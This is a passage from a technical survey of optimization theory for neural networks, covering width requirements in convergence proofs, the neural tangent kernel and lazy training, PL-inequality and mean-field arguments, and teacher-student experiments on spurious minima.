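CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images, so the n⁶ factor in the required width is about 1.6 × 10²⁸. The formula also has an unspecified constant and other factors that increase the width further. The eigenvalues of H* average ½, so λ₀ is at most ½ and 1/λ₀⁴ is at least 16. A failure probability of one in ten contributes another factor of 1,000. The required width also grows as inputs become more similar. In the two-input example, raising the inner product from 0.5 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 22,000. By contrast, the networks that fit random labels on CIFAR-10 had fewer than two million parameters in total.

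The guaranteed convergence is also much slower than convergence in practice. The number of steps needed for a given reduction in the error grows as n²/λ₀², which is at least 10¹⁰ for CIFAR-10, again up to a constant.

Most of the excess width comes from the method of proof. For 50,000 inputs, even with λ₀ = ½ and δ = 0.1, the proof allows each weight vector to move only about 3 × 10⁻¹² from its starting point, although its initial length is around 50. The limit is this tight because the proof adds up the worst possible changes in all 2.5 billion entries of the matrix, as if they all lowered the smallest eigenvalue together. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability bounds to keep the proof short, and expected sharper tools to reduce the width. A follow-up by some of the same researchers soon lowered the power of n in the required width from six to four for smooth activations.

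Experiments by Du and colleagues support the mechanism at ordinary widths. They trained networks on 1,000 random inputs with random labels, for which the formula would require at least 10¹⁸ units. In wider networks, a smaller share of the units switched on or off for a given input during training, and the weights moved less. The wider networks also converged faster, although the guaranteed rate does not depend on the width. As an explanation, they suggest that H(t) has a larger smallest eigenvalue when it is more stable.

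Oymak and Soltanolkotabi describe a "huge gap" between such theorems and practice, where about n weights in total seem to be enough. They proved a result that holds at any width and from any starting point, but it requires at least as many input dimensions as examples and an activation whose slope is always positive. A ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10 meets neither condition, because CIFAR-10 has about 3,000 input dimensions for its 50,000 images and the ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs.

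### The neural tangent kernel

The matrix H(t) is a special case of the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced for networks of any depth. For a network with one output and parameters θ₁ to θ_P, the kernel of two inputs x and x′ is

Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ) · (∂f(x′)/∂θₚ).

The neural tangent kernel is large for inputs x and x′ if the parameters that strongly affect the output on x also affect the output on x′ in the same direction. H(t) is the matrix of its values on all pairs of training inputs, counting only the hidden weights as parameters. The kernel is also defined for inputs outside the training set, so it describes how training changes the network's predictions on them.

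Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, the kernel at the random start approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation and the scale of the initial weights. For smooth activations, the kernel in this limit also stays constant over any finite training time. Under squared loss, training then becomes equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training input. The part of the error along each eigenvector shrinks at its own exponential rate, as in the two-input example.

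These results concern infinitely wide networks and a finite training time. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* that the results do not establish convergence to a global minimum. The theorem for two-layer networks does establish it, because the theorem holds at a finite width and for unlimited time.

Jacot and colleagues also measured how quickly real networks approach the limit. They trained networks with three hidden layers on a small regression problem for 200 steps. The kernel grew noticeably during training at 500 units per layer but stayed almost fixed at 10,000. In a test on 512 handwritten digits, wider networks followed the predicted path more closely. Narrower networks seemed to converge faster, possibly because a growing kernel acts like a rising learning rate.

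The kernel has become a standard tool for analyzing how networks train and how well they generalize, and *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) ranks it among the most successful. Its success in analysis does not show that it describes the networks people use.

### The objection that such training is lazy

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that the fast convergence in these theorems has little to do with neural networks. They call training lazy if the model behaves throughout like its linear approximation around the starting weights. Almost any smooth model trains lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant.

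A model with one weight shows why. Let the output be α(w² − 1) and the label be 1, and start from w = 1, where the output is zero. If α = 1, the weight must grow to √2 to fit the label, and the slope of the output with respect to w grows by 41 percent. If α = 100, the weight only needs to reach about 1.005, and the slope grows by about 0.5 percent. In the second case gradient descent is solving a nearly linear problem, so it converges quickly and reliably.

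In a two-layer network, the factor in front of the sum over units plays the role of α. Chizat and colleagues show that a factor of 1/√m, as in the convergence theorem, makes the network lazy as the width grows. With a factor of 1/m, individual units still move substantially however wide the network is. On this account, the theorem works because its choice of scale turns the network into a linear model. In their lecture notes, Du and Rangarajan don't dispute this mechanism, and they name lazy training as a key idea of the proof.

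To study the drawbacks of lazy training, Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks on labels generated by a fixed network with three hidden units. In a small two-dimensional case, training reached almost zero loss from both small and large initial weights. The units turned until they lined up with the three that had generated the labels when the initial weights were small, but barely moved when the initial weights were large, which makes the network lazy. With 100 input dimensions and 1,000 examples, the test loss rose with the size of the initial weights until it matched that of the linear approximation.

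Lazy training can also miss the global minimum. The same experimenters trained a network of 50 units on fresh examples at every step, so SGD minimized the expected loss, whose minimum was zero. It converged to a clearly positive loss when the initial weights were large. They proved that when a lazy model is not flexible enough to fit every target, gradient descent converges to a local minimum that is generally not global, because weights further from the initial ones may do better. The guarantee of a global minimum therefore requires both a lazy network and enough width for its linear approximation to fit all the data.

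They then tested two standard convolutional image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They widened VGG-11 by a factor of eight and ResNet-18 by a factor of seven, and made both networks lazy by multiplying their outputs by 10⁷.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy training | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
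| ResNet-18, lazy training | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Two older methods that learn only a linear model on fixed features had reached test accuracies of 82.3 and 84.2 percent, well above those of the lazy networks. Chizat and colleagues conclude that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks.

The theorem was apparently not meant to explain test accuracy. Du and colleagues state that they want to explain why gradient descent reaches zero training loss, and that they do not try to recover any network that generated the labels. The convergence proof gives the same guarantee for correct labels as for random ones, which nobody could predict on new inputs, so it cannot by itself explain generalization. Arora and colleagues used a separate theorem for that, which bounds the expected error of a wide two-layer network by √(2yᵀ(H*)⁻¹y/n). In their experiments, this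 quantity was clearly larger for random labels than for correct ones.

This answers the objection about test accuracy, but the lazy networks also misclassified about 40 percent of their training images, even though they had far more parameters than there were images. Chizat and colleagues trace this to the eigenvalues of the kernel. For VGG-11, a few eigenvalues were about ten times larger than all the others, which decreased steadily. Images made of random pixels produced a similar pattern, so the cause seems to be the network rather than the photographs. A lazy network with such a kernel can fit the data in principle, but some parts of the error shrink extremely slowly, as happens when two nearly identical inputs have opposite labels.

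Longer training would probably have raised the lazy networks' training accuracy, since Chizat and colleagues stopped once test accuracy levelled off. A different architecture may also help. They cite a linearized network, designed to avoid the problem, that reached 77.4 percent accuracy on the test set. Even so, ordinary training fit almost every image, while lazy training of the same architectures stalled, so the mechanism in the proof cannot be the whole reason these networks fit their data so quickly. Chizat and colleagues accept that networks with standard initial weights become lazy as all their layers grow wider without limit, but they claim that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

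## Proofs for deeper networks and for networks whose features change

The proof for one hidden layer works because the kernel matrix hardly changes while the network trains. Du and colleagues extended this idea to deep networks in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*. Their networks have D hidden layers of m units each and a smooth activation such as softplus, and gradient descent trains every layer. The kernel matrix is a sum of one matrix per layer, none of which has a negative eigenvalue, so they only had to keep the smallest eigenvalue of one of these matrices away from zero. They chose the matrix for the last hidden layer.

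Depth makes the proof harder, because a small deviation in an early layer can grow in every later layer. For a plain fully connected network with D layers and n training examples, the bound on the deviation grows by a constant factor per layer, so the required width is n⁴ times a factor exponential in D. Residual networks avoid this exponential growth because each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, and in the proof the correction is multiplied by 1/D. Over 50 layers, a deviation that doubled at each layer would end up about 10¹⁵ times larger, while one that grew by one fiftieth at each layer would end up only 2.7 times larger. The required width for a residual network is of order n⁴D², apart from factors that depend on the data. The exponential factor for plain networks arises in the analysis, and they may not really need that much width.

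Allen-Zhu, Li and Song proved at about the same time that a width polynomial in the depth is enough for plain ReLU networks, but their width involves a very high power of n. Du and colleagues give the exponent as 30, while Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, give it as 24. The required width also grows as the target loss shrinks, so at any fixed width the theorem only guarantees reaching a small positive loss. In the residual-network theorem, the width doesn't depend on the target loss, and the loss converges to zero. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song also cover SGD, and their assumptions about the data differ from those of Du and colleagues.

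### How much width the proofs require

Later proofs need far less width but add conditions. Zou and Gu improved the width bound for SGD on deep networks, and Nguyen and Mondelli proved convergence for deep networks with a single wide layer. For networks with one hidden layer, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, Chaehwan Song and colleagues, and Montanari and Zhong lowered the required width to what the literature calls moderate. The table uses Tsipory and colleagues' comparison. The fourth column gives values for CIFAR-10, where n = 50,000 and d = 3,072.

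| Proof | Hidden layers | Width | At CIFAR-10 size | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu, Li and Song | Many | n²⁴ | 6 × 10¹¹² | Covers SGD |
| Zou and Gu | Many | n¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁷⁹ | Covers SGD |
| Du and colleagues | Many | n⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁸ | Smooth activation |
| Nguyen and Mondelli | Many | n² in one layer | 2.5 × 10⁹ | Layers after the wide one never widen again |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | One | n²/d | 810,000 | Output weights stay fixed |
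| Song and colleagues | One | n^(5/3)/d | 22,000 | Bounded activation |
| Montanari and Zhong | One | n/d | 16 | Inputs uniformly random on a sphere, large output scale |

These figures leave out constants, logarithms and the effects of depth and of similar inputs, so the last row does not show that 16 units can fit CIFAR-10. A width of n/d gives about n weights in total, close to the smallest number that could fit n unrelated labels. But photographs are very different from random points on a sphere, and the large output scale is chosen to make the network lazy. In all seven proofs, the weights stay close to their starting values.

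### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

A single inequality explains why such proofs work without convexity. Write L* for the lowest attainable loss. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality is

‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ (L(θ) − L*)

for some constant μ > 0. Wherever it holds, the slope can vanish only at a global minimum, so there are no spurious local minima or saddle points. It also gives a speed. If the curvature of the loss is at most M, a gradient step with η ≤ 1/M lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖². By the inequality, this is at least ημ times the excess loss, so every step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ημ.

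The two-weight network f = w₁w₂x from the beginning of the report has a non-convex loss that can still satisfy the inequality. With x = 1, label 1 and loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the squared gradient equals 2(w₁² + w₂²) times the loss, so w₁² + w₂² corresponds to μ. It is zero only at the saddle point w₁ = w₂ = 0, so the inequality holds with a fixed positive constant in any region that excludes a neighborhood of the saddle.

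For squared loss averaged over n examples, the squared norm of the gradient is at least 2λ/n times the loss, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix at the current weights. Proving that λ stays positive during training therefore means proving a PL inequality, with some constant μ, along the training path. With infinitely small steps, the path is no longer than √(2L₀/μ), where L₀ is the initial excess loss. The inequality therefore only needs to hold within that distance of the initial weights, and the proofs for wide networks show that it does.

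However, Wang (2026) points out in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* that neural network losses generally do not satisfy the inequality globally, and that in some settings the loss falls more slowly than exponentially, which a constant μ cannot describe.

### Neurons as particles

Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that training can reach a global minimum even when the hidden units move substantially. Their argument applies to networks with one hidden layer whose output is an average over units,

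f(x) = (1/m) · [w₁σ(θ₁·x) + … + wₘσ(θₘ·x)],

where θᵢ holds the input weights of unit i, wᵢ is its output weight and σ is the activation. The factor 1/m keeps wide networks out of the lazy regime. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, give a general version of the argument.

The order of the units does not affect the output, so one can treat each unit as a particle and describe the network by the distribution of its pairs (w, θ). With infinitely many units, this distribution ρ can be continuous. The output is an average over ρ, so it is linear in ρ, and the loss is convex in ρ. This convexity does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum, because gradient descent moves each particle down the local slope of the loss and cannot move it directly to wherever it would help most. It could get stuck at a distribution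 that isn't optimal, as happens when every unit is dead.

Let V(w, θ) be the rate at which the loss changes when one adds a little of the unit (w, θ) to the network. A unit's effect is proportional to its output weight, so V(w, θ) = w · g(θ). If ρ is not optimal, convexity implies that g is nonzero for some θ, and adding a unit with that θ and an output weight of the right sign would lower the loss. The proof must also show that the network already contains such units. Petit and colleagues assume that the initial distribution covers every combination of weights. Training moves the units continuously and never leaves a gap in the distribution, so some fraction of them always have weights that make V negative. For ReLUs, Chizat and Bach could use the weaker condition that the distribution covers all directions, because rescaling a ReLU's weights only rescales its output.

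Units with negative V grow, because gradient descent changes w²/2 at the rate −V. Suppose that a fraction p of the units starts in a region where V stays below −c. After time t, the average of w² over all units is at least 2cpt, which increases without limit. But if the distribution converged to ρ, this average would approach a finite value. A distribution that is not optimal therefore cannot be the limit of training.

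The calculation also shows why the theorem gives no useful convergence rate. With c = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁶ (one useful unit in a million), the average of w² is guaranteed to grow by only 1 every five million units of time. That is enough for a contradiction because time is unlimited, but the argument allows p to be much smaller.

The argument also assumes without proof that the distribution converges, and shows that the limit is a global minimum. Petit and colleagues show that if the infinitely wide network converges, a wide enough finite network ends with a loss as close to the minimum as desired, but they give no formula for the width. Du and colleagues remark that this width may be exponential. According to Tsipory and colleagues, the usual bounds on the gap between a finite network and the infinitely wide one grow exponentially with training time. Adding noise to the updates makes it possible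 to prove a convergence rate for infinitely wide networks, but the known general estimates of that rate get exponentially worse as the noise decreases.

### GELU, SiLU and attention

Transformers often use GELU or SiLU, smooth activations that resemble the ReLU only for large inputs. Chizat and Bach's proof relies on exact scaling, which these activations lack. Petit and colleagues instead study units with very large weights, which behave almost like ReLUs. They show that a unit can stay in the useful region and keep growing if its input and output weights are both large and their ratio is neither too large nor too small.

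This version requires the inputs to have a continuous density, so it applies to the expected loss and does not directly cover training on a finite set of examples. Another of their theorems allows finite data, but it assumes that for every distribution that isn't optimal, the function |g(θ)|² has a peak that curves downwards in every direction. They do not show that ordinary learning tasks meet this condition. They also found that the original proof for bounded activations such as the sigmoid needed correcting, and they give a new one with an added assumption that the standard examples satisfy.

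Petit and colleagues extend the approach to attention by treating heads as particles. An attention head outputs a weighted average of the token vectors in a text, with weights that depend on how well pairs of tokens match. They let the number of heads in a single layer go to infinity and obtain the same kind of conditional guarantee. When each token vector has more than one entry, the guarantee depends on the assumption about peaks. Their model computes matching scores with a single trained matrix instead of the usual product of query and key matrices. It covers only one component of a transformer, without normalization, residual connections or feed-forward layers.

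### A theorem that covers whole transformers

Wang's theorem covers multi-layer transformers that normalize the input of each block, and many other networks built from feed-forward, convolutional and attention blocks. It allows the weights to move far from their initial values and requires only one layer to be wide, but it guarantees less about where training ends.

For a transformer, the condition is that the last feed-forward block has more than nd hidden units, where d is the number of values in each output. This width is linear in n, and the other layers can be narrow, but the block is still very large. Wang's set-up gives inputs and outputs the same dimension, so for CIFAR-10 the block would need about 154 million hidden units and would have more than 900 billion weights. Wang notes that the bound may not be sharp.

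With so many units, the kernel matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue μ(θ) for almost every setting of the weights. Wang proves this for analytic activations, which include GELU and tanh but not the ReLU, and for inputs drawn from a continuous distribution. Text does not directly fit the last assumption, because tokens come from a finite vocabulary. The result is an inequality of the PL type,

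‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ (2μ(θ)/n) · L(θ),

in which μ(θ) varies with the weights and can come arbitrarily close to zero.

The main theorem is that gradient descent from almost every starting point reaches a region where the gradient is smaller than a chosen tolerance. The learning rate must stay below a bound and avoid finitely many exceptional values, and the blocks may need very slight rescaling before training. The loss may still be large in that region, because μ(θ) may also be small. A separate theorem is that every stationary point outside a set of measure zero is a global minimum. This follows from the inequality, because the loss must be zero wherever the gradient is zero and μ(θ) is positive.

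Wang explicitly says that the two theorems together do not imply that gradient descent almost always finds a global minimum, because training can approach a point in the exceptional set from outside it. A model with one weight shows how common this can be. Let the output be w³ − 3w and the label 3, with loss ½(w³ − 3w − 3)². The fit is perfect at w ≈ 2.10. The quantity corresponding to μ is (3w² − 3)², which is positive except at w = 1 and w = −1, so these two points form the exceptional set. Every other stationary point is a global minimum. Yet w = −1 is a spurious local minimum with loss ½, and with small steps gradient descent converges to it from every start below 1. Global minima usually form a set of measure zero too, and training often reaches them, so the size of a set does not determine whether training ends in it.

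This model is not one of Wang's networks. Very wide transformers may have no such traps, but the theorems do not rule these traps out.

The guaranteed speed is of little practical use because it depends on values of μ that nobody knows before the run. An engineer therefore can't use the theorem to work out how many steps to take. At each step, the theorem multiplies its bound on the loss by 1 minus a quantity proportional to μ at the current weights. If μ stays above a fixed positive number, the loss falls exponentially. If μ shrinks as training proceeds, the bound may fall only polynomially, or stop falling. For example, if successive steps reduced the bound by fractions of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it would never fall below half the initial loss. The permitted learning rate also depends on a polynomial whose degree Wang does not specify. However, the rate depends on depth and on the narrower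 dimension of each weight matrix, so it need not shrink as hidden layers widen. Wang analyzes full-batch gradient descent on squared loss, and leaves SGD, Adam and weight decay for later work.

### A proof that relies on noise

Tsipory and colleagues return to the kernel matrix but do not require the weights to stay near their initial values. They study a continuous-time version of gradient descent that adds Gaussian noise of constant strength and a weak pull of the weights towards zero. The inverse temperature β sets the strength of both, and a larger β means less noise.

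The proof uses an idea from the second law of thermodynamics. The weights start from a Gaussian distribution, and the pull towards zero exactly matches it, so the distribution of the weights converges to the same Gaussian reweighted by the factor exp(−βL). The distribution of such a random process never moves further from its long-run limit. This limits how much more likely any event can become during training than it was at the start. In a wide network, a badly behaved kernel matrix is exponentially unlikely at a random start, so it remains unlikely at all later times, even though individual weights may move far.

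The expected training loss then falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on the noise, until it reaches a plateau that is above zero because the noise never stops. In the parameterization normally used in practice, the plateau's height is proportional to n/β for one hidden layer and to n²/β for deeper networks. Reducing the noise lowers the plateau but weakens the argument from thermodynamics, so the proof requires a width of order βn to compensate. A small plateau therefore requires a width of about n² for one hidden layer and n³ for deeper networks, where n³ is roughly 10¹⁴ units per layer for CIFAR-10. This is more than some of the lazy proofs need.

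The theorem applies to networks with a single output, squared loss, no bias terms, equal widths and a fixed depth. The activation must be smooth and, at least in the last hidden layer, bounded, like tanh. The inputs must all have the same length and be sufficiently distinct, but the labels can be any bounded numbers. Tsipory and colleagues prove convergence to zero loss only for networks with one hidden layer, where they switch the noise off at a fixed time and continue with plain gradient flow. The probability of success then tends to one as n grows if the input dimension grows more slowly than √n.

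They also argue that no such theorem can tolerate much more noise, because networks can fit random labels. An earlier result shows that, under this kind of noisy training, the gap between expected and training loss vanishes for large n if β grows more slowly than n. If training on random labels still reached a low loss at that noise level, the expected loss would also be low, and the network would predict random labels on new examples, which is impossible.

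In their experiments with one hidden layer, the plateaus scaled as 1/β, as the theory predicts. Under noisy training, the gradients of the outputs turned well away from their initial directions, so the network was not lazy in the usual sense. But noise can turn gradients even when the network learns nothing useful from the labels, and the proof does not show how features come to depend on the labels. The method also fails for the 1/m scaling of the particle argument, where a low plateau would require β to be at least of order nm, while the kernel argument requires m to be at least of order βn. These conditions cannot both hold for large n.

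## Recovering a planted network

When training ends with a positive loss, it is usually hard to tell whether better weights exist. Researchers can remove this doubt by using a fixed network, the teacher, to generate the labels, and training a second network, the student, to reproduce them. If the student has the same architecture as the teacher, with at least as many neurons in each layer, some choice of its weights matches the teacher exactly and gives zero loss. If training converges to a positive loss, it has therefore not found a global minimum.

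In these experiments, "overparameterized" means wider than the teacher. A student with two inputs and four hidden neurons has only 17 parameters, so it could not fit 10,000 random labels, but it can exactly fit 10,000 labels generated by a four-neuron teacher. The convergence theorems for very wide networks do not cover such a student.

### Early experiments

Sagun, Güney and colleagues (2014), in *Explorations on High Dimensional Landscapes*, trained a teacher with hidden layers of 500 and 300 ReLUs on half of the MNIST digits. They labelled the other half with the teacher's output probabilities and trained students of four sizes on these labels with SGD. No student's training cost reached zero. It ended at 0.0170 for a student of the teacher's size and 0.0168 for one with two layers of 1,200. They concluded that SGD had either got stuck or slowed down drastically on a flat part of the landscape.

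This conclusion depends on which loss the students minimized. The teacher was trained with cross-entropy, and if the students were too, the lowest loss they could reach was above zero. When a label is 90 percent "0" and 10 percent "6", even a perfect copy of the teacher has a cross-entropy of 0.33 on that image. The larger students' nearly equal losses would then suggest that they all came close to the lowest possible loss.

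Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used a simpler set-up with a minimum of exactly zero. Teacher and student both compute a plain sum of ReLUs,

f(x) = max(0, w₁·x) + … + max(0, wₙ·x),

with no biases or output weights. The teacher's k weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The expected loss then has an exact formula, so Safran and Shamir could run gradient descent on it without sampling any data. They tried 1,000 random starts for every combination of teacher and student width up to 20.

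When student and teacher had the same width, gradient descent always seemed to succeed with up to five neurons. With six or more, some runs ended at a positive loss, and the share of such runs rose with the width, apparently towards 100 percent. Far fewer runs failed when the student had one extra neuron, and none of about 171,000 runs failed when it had two or more.

Safran and Shamir also proved that the failed runs had reached true spurious minima and were not merely slow. At each end point, a computer checked with guaranteed precision that the gradient was almost zero, that the loss curved upwards in every direction, and that its third derivatives were not too large. These conditions imply that the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the end point than at its center, so a local minimum must lie inside the sphere. In every case, this minimum was within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the end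 point. The proof covers all equal widths from 6 to 20 and eleven cases with one extra neuron. Adding one neuron therefore makes training less likely to reach spurious minima but does not eliminate them.

Every failed run had a loss above 0.01. A student that always outputs zero has a loss of about 9.7 if the teacher has ten neurons, so a run can count as a failure even if it has removed nearly all of the initial error.

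### Students no wider than their teacher

The teachers in these experiments had a very regular structure. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) varied that structure and found that it strongly affects how often training succeeds. The networks have one hidden layer with biases and output weights, and all of the students' parameters are trained on 10,000 normally distributed inputs. Each run follows gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) for up to two hours of computing time. A second-order optimizer, which also uses the curvature of the loss, then refines the result for up to two more hours.

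A run counts as a success if its final loss is below 10⁻¹⁸. The exact threshold matters little, because a wide gap separates the losses of successful runs from those of failed ones. Sandbrink and colleagues drew their teachers from three distributions:

- Maximally dissimilar teachers have weight vectors that point in directions as different as possible. Half of the output weights are +1 and half are −1.
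- Standard teachers have normally distributed weights and no biases, as in most theoretical work.
- Minimally dissimilar teachers have weight vectors within 22.5 degrees of a common direction, and all their output weights are +1.

The table shows the share of completed runs that reached the global minimum. All networks use ReLUs, and each student has the same number of neurons as its teacher.

| Neurons | Inputs | Maximally dissimilar | Standard | Minimally dissimilar |
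|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 2 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 | 2 | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 4 | 4 | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| 4 | 8 | 82% | 79% | 63% |
| 4 | 16 | 73% | 63% | 48% |

More neurons make the problem harder, and more input dimensions mostly make it easier. The drop in success at 16 inputs may be related to the time limit, since a third of those runs produced no result. With 16 neurons and two inputs, success rates were 10 percent or lower, but only about a fifth of the runs finished. Sandbrink and colleagues also counted every saved run without checking that it had converged, so some failures in large networks may have been runs that were still improving.

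Other activations gave the same ranking of teachers in most settings, though the success rates differed. For tanh networks with two neurons and two inputs, about 95 percent or more of runs succeeded for every type of teacher. For softplus networks, none of 1,500 students matched a minimally dissimilar teacher with eight neurons.

### How these students fail

A ReLU with a bias has a kink, the boundary at which its output starts to rise from zero. Training can push this kink past the outermost data point, and Sandbrink and colleagues call such a neuron out of bounds. If it is inactive on all the data, it is dead, like the unit in the one-weight example. A neuron that is active on all the data contributes only a linear function. It still has a gradient, but it can stay trapped because its output weight has the wrong sign.

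Students can also get stuck at interior minima, where every kink lies inside the data. For example, two student neurons may line up with the same teacher neuron and leave another teacher neuron unmatched.

To find the source of the two kinds of failure, Sandbrink and colleagues analyzed tiny networks under idealized conditions, with infinitely many data points and output weights that are always optimal for the current hidden weights. Under these conditions, the loss for a single student neuron has no spurious minima. If the neuron starts at a large angle to the teacher neuron, its kink first moves far out and later returns. With finite data, the kink can move outside the range of the data and never return. In simulations with finite data and ordinary gradient flow, a single neuron whose output weight started with the wrong sign failed every time.

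With two neurons, the idealized landscape has interior minima when the teacher's output weights have opposite signs, but not when they have the same sign. In simulations with finite data, however, many students of same-sign teachers also failed, which suggests that their neurons had gone out of bounds. Results from larger networks fit this explanation. Same-sign teachers consistently drove more neurons out of bounds, while mixed-sign teachers led to more interior minima. High success rates required teachers with both varied directions and varied signs. Mixing the signs of minimally dissimilar teachers raised success only slightly, and giving maximally dissimilar teachers a single sign removed most of their advantage.

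The similarity between students' random starting weights and the teacher's weights predicted better than chance which students would reach the global minimum and which would lose neurons out of bounds, but not which would end at interior minima.

In the setting with four neurons and two inputs, replacing gradient flow with Adam did not raise the success rate. Success did rise substantially for all three types of teacher when the output weights learned faster and the hidden biases learned more slowly, for example by a factor of ten each. This gives the output weights time to take the right sign before the kinks move outside the range of the data. Making the biases learn faster lowered the success rate. The network, data and loss were the same in all these runs, so the differences in success came entirely from the optimization method.

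### Checking SGD against a computed optimum

Planting a teacher guarantees that zero loss is attainable, but when the objective includes a penalty on the weights, its minimum is positive and unknown. In *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems Are Copositive Programs*, Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2020) computed this minimum for small problems by turning the training of a two-layer network with weight decay into a convex problem.

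The conversion works because a ReLU can split a finite data set into active and inactive points in only a limited number of ways. For 25 points in the plane, rotating a weight vector through a full circle switches each point on once and off once, which gives 50 patterns. Within one pattern, the neuron is linear. Each pattern can therefore have its own linear model, and optimizing all the models together is a convex problem. The number of patterns grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, so the method is practical mainly for low-dimensional problems.

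Sahiner and colleagues labeled 25 points with a teacher network of 100 neurons, then trained student networks on them with SGD, five times at each width. No run with 10 neurons reached the computed optimum, but with 50 neurons the final loss was almost identical to that optimum.

The result for 50 neurons is good evidence that SGD found a global minimum. The gap at 10 neurons is harder to interpret, because only a sufficiently wide network is guaranteed to be able to reach the computed optimum. For this problem, 126 neurons are enough for that guarantee, and fewer may be. Sahiner and colleagues describe the result as SGD having trouble finding the optimum, but the student with 10 neurons may have been too small to reach it, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

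In their other tests, SGD did well on wider networks. With 1,000 neurons, it matched the computed optimum on a spiral-shaped data set of 60 points at every penalty strength they tried. It did the same on 3,000 images from CIFAR-10, after a linear transformation of the pixels that gives the minimum an exact formula. The minimum was positive in these cases, so SGD had to do more than fit every label to reach it.

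### What extra neurons do to bad minima

Splitting a neuron shows how a wider student can escape from a spurious minimum. In a student of the kind that Safran and Shamir studied, the split replaces a neuron with weights w by two neurons with weights w/2 + u and w/2 − u. If u is zero, the two halves add up to the old neuron and the loss stays the same. If u is small but not zero, the output stays the same on most inputs and rises only near the boundary w·x = 0, where one half is active and the other is not. For example, with w = (2, 0) and u = (0, 0.1), the split leaves the output on (1, 1) at 2 but raises the output on (0.05, 1) from 0.1 to 0.15.

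If the student's output is too low on average along this boundary, moving the two halves apart lowers the loss. The narrower network could not make this change, so its local minimum becomes a saddle point in the wider one. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) proved in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* that splitting a neuron turns every spurious minimum in this set-up into a saddle point, provided the lengths of the weight vectors meet a technical condition. They verified the condition only by experiment.

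Extra neurons also change the landscape around the global minima. When student and teacher both have k neurons, the loss has k! global minima, one for each order in which the student's neurons can match the teacher's, and it is strongly convex around each of them. With even one extra neuron, the loss is not convex near a typical global minimum and does not satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality there. The usual proofs of convergence therefore do not apply, even though gradient descent succeeds more often with the extra neurons. Safran and colleagues point out that the neural tangent kernel cannot explain this success, because learning even a single-ReLU teacher that way would require a student whose width is exponential in the input dimension.

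In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) found that, for smooth activations, adding one neuron per layer joins the separate global minima into a single connected set. They then compared the number of flat pieces in this set with the number formed by critical points, mostly saddles, that come from narrower networks. Duplicating some of a narrower network's neurons and dividing their output weights among the copies turns its critical points into critical points of the wide network.

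For a teacher with 30 neurons and a student with 31, each critical point of a 29-neuron network produces about 6.6 times as many pieces as there are pieces of global minima. The ratio falls towards zero as the student gets wider. It is only a rough guide to training, because many runs or hardly any can end in a given piece. With a teacher of four neurons and a student of five, the ratio is only 0.42, yet in an experiment with 50 random starts, only a fraction of the five-neuron students found a global minimum. All the students with 45 neurons found one.

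Wide students recover the teacher. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 students with ten hidden neurons each on a four-neuron teacher, using an activation function for which they could prove the form of every global minimum. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of their 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of a teacher neuron or part of a group whose output weights cancelled out, so pruning could reduce every student to four neurons.

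Widening a network does not remove all its bad minima. Şimşek and colleagues showed that saddle points of a narrow network stay saddle points in a wider one, but a local minimum can turn into saddle points, local minima or a mixture of both. For ReLU networks with bounded inputs, Jentzen and Riekert proved that every local minimum of a narrow network has a counterpart with the same outputs in every wider network. The counterpart can be built by adding neurons that are inactive on all the data. No small change to the weights activates these neurons, so they offer no way to escape the minimum. This construction was impossible in Safran and Shamir's experiments, because a ReLU without a bias is active on half of all normally distributed inputs. That may partly explain why two extra neurons were enough there, whereas Sandbrink and colleagues mention earlier work in which students twice as wide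 as their teacher rarely matched the hardest teachers.

Two recent studies also examine the effect of width. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) considers networks with squared units, whose output depends on the weights only through a single matrix. A penalty on the weights lowers the rank of the best matrix. Gradient flow reaches the global minimum once the student has enough neurons to represent a matrix of that rank. The number of neurons needed can be smaller than the number of inputs. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) reports that wider students converge in fewer steps with both SGD and Adam. It also gives a lower bound on how much one extra neuron raises the chance that the random starting weights are already close to a global minimum, and the bound is positive for sufficiently wide networks.

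### When no exact fit exists

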